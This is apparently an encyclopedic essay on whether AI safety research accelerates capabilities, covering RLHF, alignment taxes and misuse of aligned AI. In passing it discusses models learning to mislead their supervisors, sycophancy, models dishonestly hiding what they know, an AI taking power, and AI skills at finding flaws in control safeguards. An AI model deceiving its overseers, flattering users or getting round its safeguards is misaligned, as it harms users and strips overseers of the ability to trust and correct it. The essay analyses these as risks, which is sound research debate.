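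The essay also extends the criticism of overhang arguments. Safety researchers have used such arguments to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If people speed up every input for this reason, nothing is left to slow AI down. The essay leaves open whether the acceleration was bad for the world, because effects on that scale are so hard to predict. But the same difficulty makes it easy for researchers to choose whichever prediction justifies the work they already want to do.

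In a related defense, people who discuss AI capabilities for safety reasons sometimes assume that capability researchers have already thought of any idea they might share. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, replies that some questions have so many connections and plausible approaches that a newcomer can still notice something the experts missed. Cameron D. doesn't know what to do about this and suggests that the answer might be to do nothing.

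Christiano's estimate and the essay's history are compatible. The estimate describes the average effect of many safety researchers, most of whom may hardly affect capabilities, while the history is about a few people with unusual influence at leading companies. A young researcher studying calibration at a university has little reason to worry about speeding up AI, but someone deciding what a leading company will build next has much more reason to.

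### Welcoming the gains

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further than Christiano. It treats the race toward more capable AI as practically unstoppable, so it favors safety methods that also make models better, because companies will adopt those without persuasion. The ideal method would eliminate existential risk and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it. RLHF is an early, imperfect example. All the leading companies use it, probably more to avoid falling behind than out of concern about catastrophe.

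The post came out of a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it "has some probability of also advancing capabilities". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The researchers also predicted one another's answers, and expected much more hostility to capability work than the answers showed.

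The first statement is so strict that even someone who tries to avoid capability gains could disagree with it, since almost any research might advance capabilities. The survey therefore shows that most of these researchers reject an absolute ban, but not that they welcome the gains or would be right to.

A commenter objected that "alignment tax" can refer to different things. It can mean how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, or how much harder it is to build a safe AI capable of transforming society than a dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even though safe AI remains harder to build.

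Suppose a dangerous system of this kind is ten years away and a safe one is 14 years away. Researchers then find a method that makes every model more useful and brings both systems two years closer. Companies gladly adopt it because the added usefulness outweighs the cost. The dangerous system is now eight years away and the safe one 12, so the dangerous one still comes four years earlier, and people have two fewer years to prepare. The post's reply was that a negative tax doesn't by itself make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, but that the hope is to find methods powerful enough to reverse the order.

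Companies can also adopt the part of a method that makes models more useful without the part that makes them safer. Another commenter doubted that RLHF would produce less capable models if labelers were told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. OpenAI did something similar when it first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible. Commercial pressure pushes companies to adopt whatever improves the product, but they add harmlessness training only if they, their customers or regulators want it.

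Safety methods may survive competition even if they add to a company's costs. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests using expensive, especially safe AI agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are less than 1% of the total. If such an agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, using it for every task would raise a company's costs by 1,900%, while using it for one task in 100 would raise them by 19%. That is still substantial, and the company would have to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance. But if this approach works, researchers have less reason to favor safety methods that also improve capabilities.

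The scientist Michael Nielsen agrees that safety and capability work are hard to separate, but he finds this much more troubling. He considers most concrete alignment work to be capability work, and he says the false dichotomy between the two has sometimes led to bad funding decisions. He compares practical alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, and a ChatGPT that behaved as badly as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot known for its offensive posts, would have attracted far less investment.

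Nielsen describes a dilemma for anyone who thinks superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Practical alignment work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it also speeds up the arrival of systems he thinks are likely to be dangerous. He doesn't conclude that people should stop doing this work. His argument applies better to common failures than to rare ones. Companies can sell a chatbot that fails catastrophically once in ten million uses, so preventing that failure does less to make the industry possible.

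### Does RLHF hide deeper problems?

RLHF might also make dangerous problems harder to notice. It trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to people, but some harmful behavior looks fine. If RLHF removes the visible symptoms of a problem and leaves its cause in place, researchers may have trouble studying it, and companies may overestimate how safe their models are.

Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the symptoms. They can also use RLHF with a deliberately weak judge, such as a person without the relevant expertise, and have a stronger judge check the results. This produces realistic examples of a model learning to mislead its supervisors. In his view, RLHF therefore makes the most worrying failures easier to study.

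He also doubts that leaving superficial problems unfixed would push companies toward deeper solutions. If a company encounters a problem that RLHF can fix, it will probably use RLHF at that point or try one of many cruder fixes.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 supports parts of both arguments. OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem, but it became obvious within days, and researchers have since studied its causes in detail. They might not be able to do that with a model that hid its faults better.

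Christiano's answer works best if researchers use RLHF as a starting point for better methods. *What just happened?* argues that this largely didn't happen. Anthropic gave more and more of the work of checking AI behavior to AI systems, instead of developing principled ways for people to check behavior they can't easily judge. Christiano credits RLHF with helping work on more fundamental problems, but he was writing in 2023, before much of this shift. The fewer of these better methods researchers produce, the weaker the case for having accepted RLHF's side effects.

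### Models that obey bad users

A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better. This downside of safety work doesn't depend on how fast AI develops, so a researcher could contribute to it without improving a model's general knowledge or reasoning.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity to pursue goals of its own. An aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and a small group could use it to take over by force or to manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. Such deliberate misuse requires a fair degree of alignment, because the system has to follow the group's instructions.

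Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conflict can be avoided in principle, because researchers could find alignment methods that leave the risk of misuse unchanged. But they argue that many current methods plausibly increase that risk. To reduce the danger from aligned AGI, they recommend making systems more robust, controlling what they can do and, above all, governing them well.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against malicious users, but not against a malicious developer. *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that methods for preventing harmful output can also serve censorship and manipulation, and it matches current techniques with possible and actual cases of such misuse. RLHF doesn't require the forbidden subject to be dangerous, so a developer can use the same kind of comparisons to train a model to refuse to discuss bomb-making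 or a protest. Making refusals harder to get around makes both kinds of training more effective.

People also disagree about which outputs are harmful. *What just happened?* lists six kinds of harm from an Anthropic paper on provoking bad behavior in models. It calls three of them ideological: reinforcing social biases, producing offensive text and producing extremist text. It says only one, leaking personal information, is clearly nonpartisan. Many people would dispute this classification, since extremist propaganda can get people killed. The disagreement shows how much the definition of harm depends on who writes the instructions for labelers.

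Abstention training seems less open to misuse, because it teaches a model to recognize when it might be wrong rather than to follow orders. But a government could still reward a model for answering "I don't know" to questions about a massacre. The model would then be dishonestly hiding what it knows.

### Should researchers improve AI's ability to do alignment research?

RLHF researchers could describe most of their capability gains as side effects. By 2026, some safety researchers wanted to improve certain abilities on purpose, so that AI systems could take over much of the alignment work. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that an AI would need to be good at messy conceptual problems to do this work well, and that handing it over is safer while models are less capable overall. They therefore suggest speeding up the skills that alignment research needs without advancing general capabilities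 too much. AI safety writer Wei Dai has proposed making AI better at strategy so that it could help bring about a pause in AI development, but warned that this could also make things worse.

A critic on LessWrong called this kind of work a bad bet because many of the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capability research. Current models reason poorly about problems that have no answer key, and both fields are full of such problems. A method that improves one skill may also improve others. For example, adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt produced more careful answers in many fields. The technique once looked harmless, but the critic thinks it helped lead to the reasoning models companies now sell.

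The critic also doubted that a lack of ability is the main obstacle. Experiments can't easily verify that an alignment method works, so people would have to trust the AI that proposed it. A model that excels at alignment research but flatters or deceives its users wouldn't be much help. Faster capability gains would also leave less time for projects that smarter AI can't speed up much, such as passing laws.

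A researcher who builds datasets to improve AI's philosophical reasoning replied that today's models are aligned well enough that making them more capable helps safety research. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more useful than Opus 4.1 for alignment experiments. This is good evidence that a more capable assistant helps researchers who can check its work, but weaker evidence that it helps when they hand over work they can't check.

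The researcher also expected that training a model in one skill would improve its other skills less than the critic feared. Someone who speaks Ainu, a rare language of northern Japan, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without much improving their ability to debate ethics in general. Capability researchers had often told the researcher that a philosophy dataset was too far from what customers do with models to be of much use.

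In a separate post, *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, the researcher also argues that the side effects of this work are small compared with its benefits. Companies already put enormous effort into making models better at developing AI, so a few safety researchers can hardly speed that up.

Safety researchers who join a large capabilities effort can hardly do much harm or good there. Suppose 1,000 people are working to make models better at running AI experiments, and ten are working to make them better at philosophy. Five safety researchers would increase the first group's effort by 0.5% and the second's by 50%. If they join the first group, they barely accelerate AI, but they also barely help alignment, because the models would soon have learned to run experiments anyway. The main loss is the other work they could have done with their time.

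If the five researchers join the philosophy group instead, they increase its effort by 50% and can do much more good. The harm depends on how much philosophical skill transfers to AI development. But a small group could also greatly advance neglected skills that are dangerous. The researcher worries most about abilities that would help an AI take over and that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards people use to control AI.

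The critic thought it inconsistent to say that these skills are easy to improve, that they overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already made all the easy capability gains. All three can be true if the overlap is only partial. Easy gains may remain in philosophy, where right answers are hard to check, even after companies have used up those in mathematics and programming.

The critic offered to reconsider if someone could show a method that improves one narrow ability but wouldn't work just as well for others. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model on philosophy, then compare them on AI development tasks. That would measure how much the philosophy training improves AI development skills, but not whether a company could later use the same method to train other abilities.
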